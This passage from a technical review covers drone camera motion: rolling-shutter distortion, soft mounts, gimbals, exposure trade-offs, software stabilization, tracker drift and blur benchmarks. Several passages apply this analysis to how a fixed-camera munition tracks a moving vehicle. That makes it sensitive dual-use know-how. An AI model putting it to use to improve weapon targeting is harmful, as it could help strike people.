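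In one pair of datasets people walk at up to 2 metres a second, and in the other they move ten times as fast. Each of the four datasets has 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 100 for the final test. The team took two COCO-trained detectors, YOLOv8 and DETR, trained them further on each dataset and tested them on images of the same kind. The table gives each score as global shutter / rolling shutter. The stricter mAP is averaged over ten overlap thresholds.

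| Detector and pedestrians | Recall | mAP50 | Stricter mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, walking | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.44 |
| DETR, walking | 0.51 / 0.40 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.40 / 0.28 |
| YOLOv8, ten times faster | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.72 / 0.59 |
| DETR, ten times faster | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.53 / 0.48 |

Rolling shutter made almost no difference to mAP50, but the stricter score fell every time. Hu and colleagues conclude that many detectors don't need rolling-shutter correction, but that the distortion makes it harder to place bounding boxes exactly.

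The first conclusion fits the geometry, but the second is doubtful. If distortion caused the drop in the stricter score, the drop should be larger for the faster pedestrians, but it is smaller for both detectors. Someone walking at 2 metres a second moves less than 7 centimetres during the whole readout. The labels are a more likely cause. The game engine drew the boxes on the global-shutter images, while people drew those on the rolling-shutter images. In the walking training sets, the hand-drawn boxes were 29% smaller on average.

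A YOLOv8 model trained only on COCO scored an mAP50 of 0.67 on the rolling-shutter images of walkers but only 0.12 on the global-shutter ones. Removing distortion seems unlikely to make people so much harder to recognise, so the two sets probably differ in something besides the shutter.

In a test that mixed fast and slow pedestrians, YOLOv8 scored an mAP50 of 0.82 on rolling-shutter images when it had trained on such images, but only 0.63 when it had trained on global-shutter ones. A deployed detector could lose the same accuracy if its training images came from global-shutter cameras. But the mismatch in labels affects this comparison too, so the shutter may account for only part of the loss.

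The pedestrians were also the only things moving. The cameras did not turn or vibrate, and the images contained almost no blur. As of December 2026, no published test appears to compare a detector's accuracy on rolling-shutter and global-shutter footage from a real drone. Without one, the best guide is the geometry, which suggests that blur usually does more harm than distortion for distant targets.

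### Correcting the distortion

Given the camera's motion during the readout, software can move each row or pixel back to where a global shutter would have recorded it. It can estimate that motion from successive frames or get it from a gyroscope.

Baker and colleagues track points from one frame to the next. Each point shows how far the camera moved over an interval of about one frame, and for points lower in the image, that interval starts and ends slightly later. Their method combines these overlapping intervals, assuming that the movement is mostly smooth, to estimate the faster motion within each frame and redraw the image. They found little benefit in estimating the motion more than about 30 times per frame. At 30 frames a second, that is 900 estimates a second, which is enough in principle for a 150-hertz vibration. But if the vibration's frequency is an exact multiple of the frame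 rate, the camera is in almost the same position each time it reads a given row, so the method detects almost no movement between frames.

Newer methods use neural networks. Many measure how each pixel moves between frames and use a fraction of that movement as the correction, which assumes constant speed. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rolling Shutter Correction with Intermediate Distortion Flow Estimation* that real motion is seldom so regular. Their network directly predicts, for each pixel of the corrected image, where to look in the recorded one. Their main version uses three frames to correct the middle one, so in live video it has to wait for the next frame, which takes 33 milliseconds at 30 frames a second. Three earlier networks in their comparison took between 28 and 131 milliseconds per image on a powerful graphics card. Cao and colleagues describe theirs as more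 efficient, but it would probably still be difficult to run on a cheap drone.

Correcting rolling shutter with a gyroscope takes much less computing. In *Digital Video Stabilization and Rolling Shutter Correction using Gyroscopes* (2011), Karpenko, Jacobs and colleagues add up a gyroscope's readings to find the camera's orientation when the sensor records each row, then turn all the rows to a common orientation. In practice they divide the frame into about ten strips. An iPhone 4 could do this at 30 frames a second. *GaVS* (2025) uses much the same approach, with blocks of rows, to prepare video for three-dimensional reconstruction.

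The method corrects only rotation, which causes most of the distortion when the scene is far away. It also crops the edges of the picture and does not remove blur. Karpenko and colleagues warn that the method fails if the timing is slightly wrong. In a steady turn, an error of one millisecond shifts the example image by 1.1 pixels without changing its shape. For a 150-hertz wobble, the same error leaves nine tenths of the wobble uncorrected, and with a slightly larger error the correction increases the wobble.

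The software therefore needs an accurate readout time. *Cross-Correlation-Based Structural System Identification Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* assumes that the readout fills the whole interval between frames, but for the RunCam 5 at 30 frames a second, that assumption gives about twice the measured value. *Rolling Shutter*, a guide to the free stabilization program Gyroflow, suggests filming a light that flashes at a known rate and counting the bands in the image. A light flashing 1,000 times a second produces about 20 bands in a 20-millisecond readout.

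Fast vibration is harder to correct than a turn. Karpenko and colleagues' gyroscope took 100 readings a second, too few to follow a 150-hertz vibration, and dividing each frame into ten strips gives only about three strips per wave. A faster gyroscope and narrower strips would solve this, but the readings may still be poor. Gyroflow's *Features* lists vibration on hard-mounted FPV cameras as an example of bad gyroscope data. The program can correct such data by measuring movement from the video.

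Without gyroscope data, a single image doesn't contain enough information to tell rolling-shutter distortion from the real shape of objects. A post that leans in the image may really lean, or it may be upright and have been recorded by a turning camera. A truck that looks 3% too tall may be a taller truck. Software has to estimate the distortion from what scenes usually look like. Older methods use clues such as lines that ought to be straight, and *Single Image Rolling Shutter Removal with Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that methods based on curves do badly in scenes with little structure, which presumably include fields and woodland.

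Mo and colleagues measured how much gyroscope readings improve rolling-shutter correction. In two test sequences, pixels were out of place by an average of 5.7 and 6.6 pixels. Their network reduced this error to 2.3 and 1.8 pixels using the image alone, but it failed to improve 7% of the frames in one sequence and 14% in the other. With gyroscope readings, the error fell below one pixel in both sequences. They tested the corrected images with visual odometry but not with a detector, so the gain for recognition is unknown.

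### Global-shutter sensors

A global shutter records every row at the same moment, so a turn can't slant the image and vibration can't make it wavy. Both can still blur it, and vibration still shifts the whole image between frames.

A global shutter needs extra circuitry in every pixel, because the pixels in an ordinary sensor can't store their readings until readout. In 2016, according to Vautherin and colleagues, manufacturers made global-shutter sensors only with moderate numbers of pixels. *Rethinking Video with a Universal Event-Based Representation* (2024) still describes them as generally too expensive for consumer devices. For recognition, the loss of resolution could outweigh the benefit of a global shutter, because distant targets already cover so few pixels.

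In Vautherin and colleagues' flights, the survey drone with the global shutter had horizontal errors of 1.3 and 1.5 centimetres, smaller than the corrected Phantom's, but its equipment was much more expensive. A faster rolling shutter also helped. The DJI Inspire 1, with a readout of 30 milliseconds, had uncorrected errors of 4.2 and 4.4 centimetres, compared with 13.5 and 17.9 for the Phantom at the same speed. Halving the readout time halves the slant from a turn. It also halves the number of waves that a 150-hertz vibration produces in the image, but not their amplitude.

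## What gimbals, damping and software stabilization remove and leave

A faster readout or a global shutter changes how a camera records its own movement, but doesn't reduce that movement. Builders can reduce it with a soft mount or a gimbal. They can also shorten the exposure, so that the camera moves less while taking each image, or realign the frames in software afterwards.

### Soft mounts

A soft mount puts rubber, gel or foam between the airframe and the camera. The camera then behaves like a weight on a spring, with a natural frequency at which it swings most easily. If the airframe shakes much faster than that, the camera barely has time to follow. If the airframe moves much more slowly, as in a turn, the camera follows it completely. Near the natural frequency, the camera swings further than the airframe does. Leaving out friction, the standard formula is:

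share of vibration reaching the camera = 1 ÷ |1 − (vibration frequency ÷ natural frequency)²|

Without friction, a mount with a natural frequency of 50 hertz passes on about 8% of a 180-hertz vibration but amplifies a 55-hertz vibration nearly fivefold. Friction in real rubber greatly reduces that amplification but also lets more of the high-frequency vibration through.

*A Survey of Practical Design Considerations of Optical Imaging Stabilization Systems* (Dahlin Rodin, de Alcantara Andrade and colleagues, 2019) describes a flight test of such a mount on a multicopter. The researchers most wanted to remove vibration near 270 hertz, so they chose a mount with a natural frequency of about 50 hertz. It significantly reduced the overall vibration but slightly amplified the rotors' vibration, which was also at about 50 hertz. The strongest vibration on the DJI Matrice 300 that Lamaka and colleagues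 flew was at 45 to 55 hertz, so the same mount might have made that drone's images worse. According to the survey, builders commonly try a few dampers and keep the one that works best.

A soft mount can also let the camera tilt, and tilting causes almost all vibration blur. It doesn't help with loose parts inside the camera either. One project flew the same camera on a small drone and a crewed aircraft. The lens fitted loosely, and the image shifted by up to 5 pixels. The problem was more noticeable on the drone, even though its camera sat on anti-shock material.

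### How much rotation a gimbal cancels

In a gimbal, a gyroscope measures the camera's rotation and motors turn the camera the other way. Engineers describe the result with a rejection curve, which gives the share of the aircraft's rotation that remains at each frequency:

rotation left in the camera = S(f) × rotation of the aircraft

S(f) is near 0 where the gimbal removes almost everything and 1 where it has no effect. Above 1, the gimbal makes the motion worse. Baskın and Leblebicioğlu (2016), in *Robust stabilization loop design for gimbaled electro-optical imaging system*, give a target curve for a gimbal with a control bandwidth of 10 hertz, which is roughly the highest frequency at which it still reduces motion. Their formula produces these values:

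| Frequency of the aircraft's rotation | Share left in the camera |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 1% |
| 2 Hz | 4% |
| 5 Hz | 27% |
| 10 Hz | 100% |
| 14 Hz | 115% |
| 50 Hz | 102% |
| 180 Hz | 100% |

This gimbal would remove nearly all of a slow tilt and none of the motor vibration. It is much larger than a small drone's gimbal, but the curve has the same general shape for any gimbal.

Delay is one reason engineers can't simply raise the bandwidth. The gyroscope readings in this gimbal arrived 4.5 milliseconds late. That delay hardly matters at 2 hertz, but at 111 hertz it is half a cycle, so the motors would push the camera the wrong way. The structure also resonates at high frequencies, where a strong correction can make the gimbal unstable.

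A gimbal's motors handle only slower motion, so other parts have to deal with faster motion. Dahlin Rodin and colleagues describe a small gimbal in which the motors handle motion below 5 hertz, the camera's own inertia resists motion between 5 and 20 hertz, and the soft mount handles everything faster.

Software can make up for some of a gimbal's delay by predicting repeating motion. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed and Data-Driven Composite Disturbance Separation and Predictive Control*, worked with a commercial gimbal that took 59 milliseconds to respond to a command. Their controller learns the frequency of a repeating disturbance and corrects for its next cycles in advance. In simulations with steady disturbances at 0.5 to 2 hertz, it cut pointing error by 58% compared with a simpler controller.

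In one simulated run, the frequency jumped from 1 to 1.6 hertz. For the next two seconds the predictive controller had a larger error than the simpler one, 0.46 degrees against 0.32, and it took about ten seconds to adapt to the new frequency. Prediction should therefore help a drone on a steady course more than one that keeps changing speed and direction.

### Published figures for small gimbals

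The next table converts published figures into pixels for the example camera, where one degree is about 11 pixels. The figures for the Mavic 4 Pro and the Matrice 4, two recent camera drones, come from their maker, DJI. The low-cost gimbal is one that Gašparović and Jurjević fitted to a hobby quadcopter in *Gimbal Influence on the Stability of Exterior Orientation Parameters* (2017).

| Gimbal and conditions | Published figure | In the example camera |
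|---|---|---|
| Mavic 4 Pro, hovering without wind | ±0.001° | ±0.01 pixels |
| Mavic 4 Pro, sport mode | ±0.005° | ±0.06 pixels |
| Matrice 4, conditions not given | ±0.007° | ±0.08 pixels |
| Predictive controller, indoor hover | 0.35° and 0.77° (typical error on two axes) | 4 and 9 pixels |
| Low-cost gimbal, hand-rotated, motors off | 0.4–0.5° (standard deviation) | 4–5 pixels |
| Low-cost gimbal, in flight | 0.8–2.1° (standard deviation) | 9–24 pixels |

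The figures differ so much mainly because they measure different things. DJI gives a range for "angular vibration", which presumably means fast jitter. Gašparović and Jurjević compared the camera's angle in pictures taken seconds apart, so their figures include slow drift. A drift of one degree per second blurs a 10-millisecond exposure by only a tenth of a pixel. Their figures therefore measure how well the gimbal holds its direction, not how sharp its pictures are.

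Only the DJI figures are directly relevant to blur. In a simulation that Dahlin Rodin and colleagues describe, a vibration of about half a pixel to each side made no visible difference to an image, while one of about two pixels blurred all of it. By that standard, the jitter of either DJI drone is harmless through a wide lens. But in 4K video through the Matrice 4's telephoto lens, jitter of ±0.007 degrees is about two pixels to each side, the amount that blurred the whole image in the simulation.

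DJI also gives little or no account of how it measured its own figures. *Adaptive Disturbance Suppression Method for Servo Systems Based on State Equalizer* compares images from the Global Hawk, a very large reconnaissance drone, at stabilization accuracies of 15 and 8 microradians, or about 0.0009 and 0.0005 degrees. If DJI's figures are taken at face value, a one-kilogram Mavic in still air would nearly match the Global Hawk's 15-microradian accuracy.

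Independent tests show that gimbals hold their direction less well as the flight gets rougher. *Airborne Intelligent System for Abnormal Pig Behavior Identification and Locking* reports an angle error of ±1.2 degrees in a hover, ±2.1 degrees at 3 metres a second and ±2.4 degrees while changing height. Gašparović and Jurjević found that a gimbal made the camera's angle about three times steadier in manual flight indoors and six times steadier on a smooth automatic course outdoors. They left out the pictures from the ends of each outdoor pass, where the drone turned round, and called those turns the hardest manoeuvres for a gimbal.

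### Motion that gimbals do not cancel

A gimbal that holds the camera's direction steady doesn't remove blur from the aircraft's travel. Many small drones carry a two-axis gimbal, which can point the camera but can't keep the horizon level, so rolling about the line of sight still blurs the outer parts of the image.

Gimbals also have mechanical stops. DJI tells developers that the stops are there because cables limit how far the mount can turn and because the landing gear must stay out of the picture. On the Matrice 4, software limits the camera's roll to 47 degrees and its pan to 60. The aircraft never tilts by more than 35 degrees, which leaves the gimbal some room, but an FPV drone can roll right over, which would exceed those gimbal limits.

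The Mavic 4 Pro can pan only 22 degrees to each side. A drone turning at 100 degrees a second would reach that limit in about a fifth of a second. After that, the camera would turn with the drone, and the image would blur as if the drone had no gimbal.

A gimbal's reference for straight ahead can also change each time it starts up. *A Modular Dual-Camera Pipeline for Micro-Inspection Using Aerial Robots* (2026) reports differences of up to 1.3 degrees on a stationary drone. At 10× zoom, this shifted the view by about 448 pixels, or 35% of the image width, which causes no blur but can push a target out of the picture.

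A gimbal also adds weight. Dahlin Rodin and colleagues estimate that adding 5% to a drone's weight shortens its flight by about 7%. For an aircraft that flies once, the shorter flight and the price are good reasons to leave the gimbal off.

Some cameras instead use optical image stabilization, which moves only the lens or the sensor. Like a gimbal, it acts before the sensor records the light, so it can prevent blur. Researchers tested one such system against vibrations of 6 to 12 hertz, far slower than a small drone's motors spin.

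### Shorter exposures

The simplest remedy is to shorten the exposure, which also works on a fixed camera. Shortening it from 10 milliseconds to 1 reduces the blur from flight and turning tenfold. Blur from fast vibration shrinks less predictably, because it then depends on when in the vibration cycle the exposure occurs.

Cutting the exposure to a tenth also cuts the light collected to a tenth, a loss of 3.3 stops (each stop is a halving). Photons arrive at random moments, and the random variation in a photon count is about the square root of the count. A pixel that detects 1,000 photons has noise of about 32, so the signal is about 32 times the noise. With 100 photons, the noise is about 10 and the signal is about 10 times the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of 3.2.

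Suppose a vehicle is 10% brighter than the road. In the longer exposure, the difference is 100 photons per pixel, about three times the noise. In the shorter one, it is 10 photons, the same as the noise. A vehicle that covers many pixels still stands out, but a distant one may not. Turning up the camera's gain brightens the picture but doesn't make the vehicle stand out more, because it amplifies the noise as well.

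In poor light the loss is worse, because the sensor's electronics add their own noise. If that noise is equivalent to 5 photons, going from 100 photons to 10 lowers the signal-to-noise ratio more than fivefold. Noise, like blur, can make a detector miss objects, so the best exposure depends on both light and motion.

Cheap cameras often set the exposure automatically and lengthen it as the light fades. Gašparović and Jurjević had to write scripts to hold their action camera's exposure at about one millisecond.

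Software can recover some of the lost light by aligning several short exposures and adding them together. Dahlin Rodin and colleagues show a picture made from four 0.3-second exposures that is sharper than a single 1.8-second exposure. Where photon noise dominates, ten 1-millisecond frames could in principle match the noise of one 10-millisecond frame. But ten frames take 0.3 seconds to record at 30 frames a second. A vehicle moving at 10 metres a second travels 3 metres in that time, so it smears if the software aligns the frames to the ground.

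### Software video stabilization

Software can also steady a video after recording. *GaVS* describes the three steps this usually takes. The program first estimates how the camera moved, as in rolling-shutter correction. It then smooths that path to remove the shake but keep the movement the pilot intended. Finally, it shifts, turns or bends each frame to show what a camera on the smooth path would have recorded.

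Stabilization software usually estimates camera movement by matching feature points between frames. *Ozone* (2026), a platform for traffic research, uses points on buildings and lane markings. Points on moving objects would distort the estimate, and *Advanced computer vision for extracting georeferenced vehicle trajectories from drone imagery* (2024) lists this distortion as part of the main challenge, along with balancing speed and accuracy. Blur also makes movement harder to estimate because it leaves fewer points to match.

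Shifting a frame leaves an empty strip along one edge, so most programs crop the picture. To absorb a swing of 5 degrees in every direction, the example image needs a margin of 56 pixels on each side, and together these margins take up 23% of its area. In a turn of 100 degrees a second, the scene moves about 37 pixels per frame, which uses up the margin in under two frames. The software then has to let the picture turn with the drone, much as a gimbal does when it reaches its stops.

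Smoothing also adds delay if the program uses later frames to decide how to move the current one. At 30 frames a second, looking 15 frames ahead delays the video by half a second. This doesn't matter for recorded film, but *Real-Time Optical flow-based Video Stabilization for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2017) points out that some detection and tracking tasks need each frame immediately. Smoothing that uses only past frames avoids this delay but is worse at telling a shake from the start of a turn.

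Software stabilization does not remove blur, because shifting a frame only moves pixels in which the light is already mixed. If a jolt smears one frame by 11 pixels, the stabilized video shows a vehicle in the right place in that frame, but as a streak. Steady video can therefore still flicker between sharp and blurred frames.

Shifting can slightly soften even a sharp frame. The simplest way to move an image by half a pixel is to average neighbouring pixels, which reduces the contrast of stripes 4 pixels apart to 71% of its original value. This loss is negligible for a vehicle 200 pixels long but significant for one 6 pixels long.

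### Whether stabilization improves recognition

Measurements of recognition on the same drone footage with and without stabilization are hard to find. Researchers mostly treat the benefit as obvious, and it is obvious for measuring movement. In *VRUD* (2026), a set of drone videos of mixed traffic, camera jitter made stationary objects appear to change position between frames, so the team stabilized the videos to put all detections in one coordinate system. Stabilization can be imperfect, and *Ozone* includes a further correction step because the remaining drift would bias the vehicles' positions.

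A detector that handles one image at a time has much less to gain from stabilization. Shifting the whole image by 20 pixels should make little difference to it, while cropping and softening could make it slightly less accurate. A program can avoid both by running the detector on the original frame and then correcting only the box positions. A tracker is more likely to benefit, because stabilization keeps a stationary target near where the tracker last found it.

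How good a stabilized video looks is a poor guide to how well a detector will work on it. *CamFlow+* (2026) describes viewers' perception as the final test of stabilization, which is reasonable for phone videos, but a detector can still miss a vehicle in the blurred frames of a video that looks smooth to a person.

### Footage from camera drones and fixed cameras

These differences limit how far test results carry over from one aircraft to another. At the start of a hard turn, a camera in a gimbal, like those used for VisDrone and UAVDT, can stay almost still for a moment, while a fixed camera turns with the aircraft at once. A detector's accuracy on a camera drone's footage is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on a munition with a fixed camera, even when both fly over the same vehicles in the same light.

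Some civilian aircraft also carry fixed cameras. Fisher and Sharma (2017), in *Rudder Augmented Trajectory Correction for Small UAV to Minimize Lateral Image Errors*, call them simple and robust, but note that image quality falls as the aircraft tilts away from its intended attitude. They changed the autopilot to correct the aircraft's course partly with the rudder so that it banked less, and flight tests showed significantly less roll. This suits a survey aircraft flying a straight line, but a munition following a moving vehicle has less freedom in how it turns.

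Stabilizing footage from a fixed camera before adding it to a dataset removes the jumps between frames but leaves the blur. A tracker tested on that footage has an easier task than it would in flight.

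## Fast turns and the loss of a tracked target

A fast turn can make a tracker lose its target even when every frame is sharp. When the example camera turns at 100 degrees a second, the scene moves about 37 pixels per frame, so a target 12 pixels wide jumps about three times its width. A shorter exposure or a global shutter doesn't reduce the jump, because it depends only on how far the camera turns between frames.

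### How a tracker follows a target

Most trackers start with a template, a stored record of how the target looked when the operator or the detector chose it. In each new frame, the tracker searches only a window around the target's last position. It compares the template with each place in the window, takes the best match as the target's new position and moves the window there. Many trackers then update the template to match changes in the target's appearance.

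*Learning Motion Blur Robust Vision Transformers with Dynamic Early Exit* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly typical tracker. It lowers the scores of matches far from the middle of its search window, on the assumption that targets rarely move far between frames.

A small search window reduces computation and keeps the tracker away from lookalikes elsewhere in the picture. In *AE-UAV* (2026), a set of recordings of drones filmed from other drones, poor light affected the best trackers only mildly, whereas detectors had to search the whole view, where night-time noise produced false candidates. The recordings came from event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of whole pictures, so the size of the benefit may differ in ordinary video.

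### How fast motion breaks the lock

If the window is four times as wide as the target, a common choice, then for a 12-pixel target it extends 24 pixels to each side of the last position. A 37-pixel jump puts the whole target outside the window, and the tracker can only pick the best match from patches of road and grass. The target's centre leaves the window at any turning rate above about 64 degrees a second. The same jump would hardly matter for a 200-pixel target, which would have an 800-pixel window. As with blur from rotation, the problem is worst for distant targets.

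Slow processing makes the jump between searches bigger. In *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications*, Borne, Notin and colleagues (2026) found that two modern trackers could process about 10 frames a second on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots. At that rate, the example scene moves 112 pixels between searches. When they simulated the same slowdown on a standard set of drone videos, one tracker's box overlapped the target well enough in 64% of frames, down from 80%.

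A tracker can estimate how fast the target is moving across the image and place its search window where it expects the target to be. This works in a steady turn but can fail at the start of a sudden one. The tracker in *Continuous Ground-Truth Construction and a Recovery Policy for Air--Water Robotic Tracking* (2026) also widens its window as it becomes less certain of the target's position, and searches more widely still if that fails. A wider window makes a false match more likely, since doubling its width and height quadruples the area in which a lookalike can appear.

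The target may also leave the picture. The edge of the example image is 45 degrees from the centre, and the drone turns that far in less than half a second. For *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filmed 42 long videos from a small DJI camera drone that they deliberately flew hard. Many targets left the view and returned at a different size and angle. In VisDrone and UAVDT, by contrast, the great majority of targets have a single unbroken track.

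A target can stay in view but stop resembling the tracker's template. Rolling at 100 degrees a second rotates the image by only 3.3 degrees per frame, but after half a second the target is rotated 50 degrees from the template. Automatic exposure can also make the target darker than its template, because the camera shortens its exposure when the drone banks and bright sky fills much of the frame.

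In *BioDrone*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 20 trackers on 600 videos they collected from a drone whose flapping wings shake the camera badly. Most of the leading trackers lost the target after tens of frames, or within about three seconds, though they could follow targets for thousands of frames on ordinary test videos. The shaking explains only part of this difference because the targets were also very small, and quadcopters shake differently from flapping-wing drones.

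### Drift

A tracker that never updates its template may lose a target that turns or changes colour in shadow, but one that does update may learn parts of the background. *Understanding and Diagnosing Visual Tracking Systems* (2015) describes this as a trade-off between adapting to new examples and drifting to the background. Drift often starts with a small error, such as a box placed partly on the road in a blurred frame. The update then adds some road to the template, and the next match lands a little further from the vehicle.

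Suppose the tracker makes each new template from 90% of the old one and 10% of the latest image. If it slips from a car onto a bush and stays there for 20 frames, or two thirds of a second, the car makes up only 12% of the template (0.9^20). The rest is bush, so the bush matches the template well in every frame. The tracker's confidence is high because the score measures how well the image matches the template, not whether the template still shows the car.

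Drift is more dangerous than a loss that the tracker declares. After a declared loss, the operator or the software can search again or break off. After drift, the screen still shows a steady box with a good score while the aircraft steers towards the wrong object. An attentive operator may notice, but a small target is hard to check on a shaky video feed, and there is little time when a munition is close to its target.

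*STORM* (2025) compares its own system for tracking an object's position and orientation, also called STORM, with an established one, FoundationPose. Both lost the object when the camera rotated. STORM has a separate check for failure, so it detected the loss and found the object again, while FoundationPose had no such check and kept drifting. The check added about 14 milliseconds to each cycle, nearly half the time between frames at 30 frames a second.

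Other designs try to keep bad images out of the template. Borne and colleagues update it only when confidence is high. *SDG-Track* (2025) updates it only after the target's shape in the image has been stable for 50 frames in a row. *BackTrack* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses a new template to track the target backwards through earlier frames, and rejects the template if the result is unreliable. In *Performance Evaluation Methodology for Long-Term Visual Object Tracking* (2019), a tracker that never updates its template lost little accuracy on long videos, probably because errors could not build up in the template.

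These precautions reduce drift but don't rule it out. Borne and colleagues acknowledge that a false match with a high score still passes their checks, a problem they call common to all kinds of trackers. The tracker in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) was designed to resist lookalikes, but it still lost track of a white rabbit against an avalanche nearly halfway through a video.

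Tests on recorded video can also make trackers look better than they are. Borne and colleagues point out that the camera in a recording keeps following the target after the tracker has lost it, so the tracker may find it again by luck. On an aircraft that steers by its tracker, the camera would follow the wrong object. The researchers therefore also measure how much of each video passes before the first complete miss, a frame in which the tracker's box doesn't touch the target.

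### Trackers on damaged video

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced UAV-C, the broadest test of trackers on degraded drone footage, in *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions*. They added 18 kinds of artificial damage at several strengths to 193 drone videos, for a total of more than 10,000 sequences including the originals, and ran 12 trackers on them without retraining.

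The table gives the average loss across the 12 trackers, relative to their scores on the undamaged videos. Success measures how well the tracker's box overlaps the true one, and precision measures how close the box's centre is to the true centre.

| Damage | Loss of success | Loss of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 18.2% | 9.2% |
| Defocus | 13.8% | 9.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 13.7% | 9.9% |
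| Zoom blur | 68.0% | 72.9% |
| Rain and defocus | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| Defocus and noise | 36.3% | 32.0% |
| Rain and noise | 39.1% | 35.9% |
| Rain, defocus and noise | 51.3% | 47.9% |

Motion blur reduced success twice as much as precision, which suggests that the trackers often stayed near the target but fitted their boxes badly. Combining types of damage could lower success much more than each type did alone. Rain reduced success by 3.3% and noise by 20.3%, but the two together reduced it by 39.1%. None of the combinations in UAV-C includes motion blur, so it doesn't cover the mixture of motion blur and noise that a fast drone records in poor light.

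Part of the 68% loss under zoom blur may come from scoring against misplaced boxes rather than from the blur itself. Researchers usually simulate zoom blur by averaging several enlarged copies of a frame, which also shifts objects away from the centre. Liu and colleagues don't mention moving the ground-truth boxes to match.

UAV-C also differs from a hard turn in two ways. It damages every frame, including the one from which the tracker takes its template, whereas an operator would normally choose a target in a clear frame and encounter the blur later. The added blur doesn't change how far the target moves between frames, so the motion-blur figure measures the harm from a smeared appearance but not from the target's jump between frames.

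Wu and colleagues trained a tracker to cope with blurred targets. During training they gave the network each template with an artificially blurred copy, and penalised differences between its features for the two. This training adds no computation in flight. They also let the network skip some of its later layers to save time. On the UAVDT videos flagged for motion blur, the complete tracker scored 7.0 points higher in precision and 5.0 in success than the same tracker without these changes. On videos flagged for camera motion, the gains were 7.9 and 5.5 points.

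However, the gains were even larger, at 11.7 and 9.1 points, on videos where the target changed size, so the training may have improved the tracker generally rather than making it resistant to blur in particular. Across five sets of drone videos, the blur training alone added an average of more than 2 points of precision and more than 1 point of success.

### Compensating for camera motion

Software can reduce the target's jump between frames. It estimates the camera's movement from points in successive frames, as video stabilization does, and shifts the target's last position to match before searching for the target again.

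Borne and colleagues combined this method with an estimate of the target's own motion. In simulations at 10 tracker frames a second, with artificial obstacles passing in front of the targets, their full system kept the target for an average of 60% of each video before the first complete miss, compared with 48% without camera compensation. In the videos with the fastest motion, the full system raised the average from 16% to 24% with one tracker and from 15% to 25% with another.

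The benefit disappeared on real hardware. With everything running on the Jetson, one tracker went from 51.0% to 51.3% and the other from 51.0% to 49.8%. The researchers attribute this to delays in passing data between parts of the program, which made the camera-motion estimates arrive late. They also warn that motion blur can spoil these estimates, and blur is worst in hard turns, when tracking depends most on the estimates.

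Ye and colleagues tested compensation in trackers that follow many objects at once, and counted identity switches, in which the tracker gives one object's label to another. Compensation cut the switches from 1,123 to 583 in one tracker and from 439 to 256 in a second, but only from 6,731 to 6,452 in a third. The first two improved most in the videos with the most violent camera motion. False detections rose slightly in all three.

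In *JitTrack*, Shan and Zhang (2026) of Peking University trained a tracker on target positions that they had shifted and rotated as a turning drone would, so the network itself learned to correct for the movement. In real flights, their drone had to follow one target while a second person kept walking across it. The original tracker failed in all ten flights, and the new one succeeded in 90% of its trials. This is good evidence that a tracker can keep its target through sharp turns, but it comes from only one set-up, in which the drone also carried a laser scanner to help locate the target. On recorded VisDrone videos, two rival trackers kept identities more accurately than the new one.

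Camera compensation can also help a detector. Delibaşoğlu (2021), in *UAV IMAGES DATASET FOR MOVING OBJECT DETECTION FROM MOVING CAMERAS*, describes the older idea of aligning the previous frame or a stored background with the current frame and subtracting one from the other, so that mostly moving objects remain. One such method produced many false detections when the camera moved fast.

In *Decoupling Ego-Motion from Target Dynamics via Dual-Interval Motion Cues for UAV Detection*, Wang and Zhang (2026) instead use the difference between frames as a hint. They compare the current frame with the previous one and with the one five frames back, and a small version of YOLOv8 gives extra weight to the areas that changed in both comparisons. This does little to help detect parked vehicles.

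On VisDrone video, mAP50 rose from 22.8 to 25.8, at 37 frames a second on a small onboard computer. Each mAP50 figure is an average of three training runs that varied by more than a point, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The alignment assumes flat ground or a camera that only rotates, and it gets worse in low flight, where near objects shift more than far ones. At an operating threshold of 0.4, the only one Wang and Zhang examined, the new detector found 28,051 objects and the ordinary one found 28,280, so the higher mAP50 did not mean more detections there.

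## Measured accuracy losses under blur

Testers need a sharp and a blurred picture of the same scene to measure how much accuracy a detector loses to blur. A drone in flight records only one of the two, so nearly all published figures come from sharp pictures that researchers blurred on a computer. Each method of adding blur reproduces only part of what happens on a drone.

### How researchers make test blur

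The simplest way to simulate motion blur is to replace each pixel with the average of the pixels along a short straight line. Sayed and Brostow (2020) point out in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* that ImageNet-C and COCO-C, two widely used collections of artificially damaged photographs, contain only this straight-line motion blur. The shape is reasonable, because short exposures on a drone mostly produce straight smears. But the method blurs the whole picture equally, while the smear from a real turn or roll varies across the frame.

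Straight-line blur can also move an object away from its label. If the smear starts at the object's original position and runs to one side, the object's centre shifts by half the blur length, so an 11-pixel smear shifts a 15-pixel vehicle by 5.5 pixels. A box of the right size, centred on the streak, then overlaps the old label by a ratio of 0.46, and the scoring program counts a miss even though the detector found the vehicle. Sayed and Brostow found this mismatch in both collections. At their most severe blur, a detector trained on off-centre blur scored up to 8 to 10 points of mAP50 lower than one trained on centred blur.

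*Modeling the Performance of Image Restoration from Motion Blur* (Boracchi and Foi, 2012) simulates a shaking hand instead. A guide to their software, *Motion Blurred Images Generation*, describes a point that moves across the image in small steps. At each step the program gives the point a random push and a pull back towards its previous position. Occasionally it adds a jerk that roughly reverses the movement, as when a photographer presses the button. The point's path becomes the blur kernel, which is a straight line when these disturbances are turned off.

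Boracchi and Foi also add noise that depends on exposure time, so a longer exposure gives more blur and less noise, as in a real camera. Tests that use only their motion paths leave out this trade-off. The model still applies one blur kernel to the whole picture, and its hand-like motion poorly represents a motor that shakes the camera 180 times a second.

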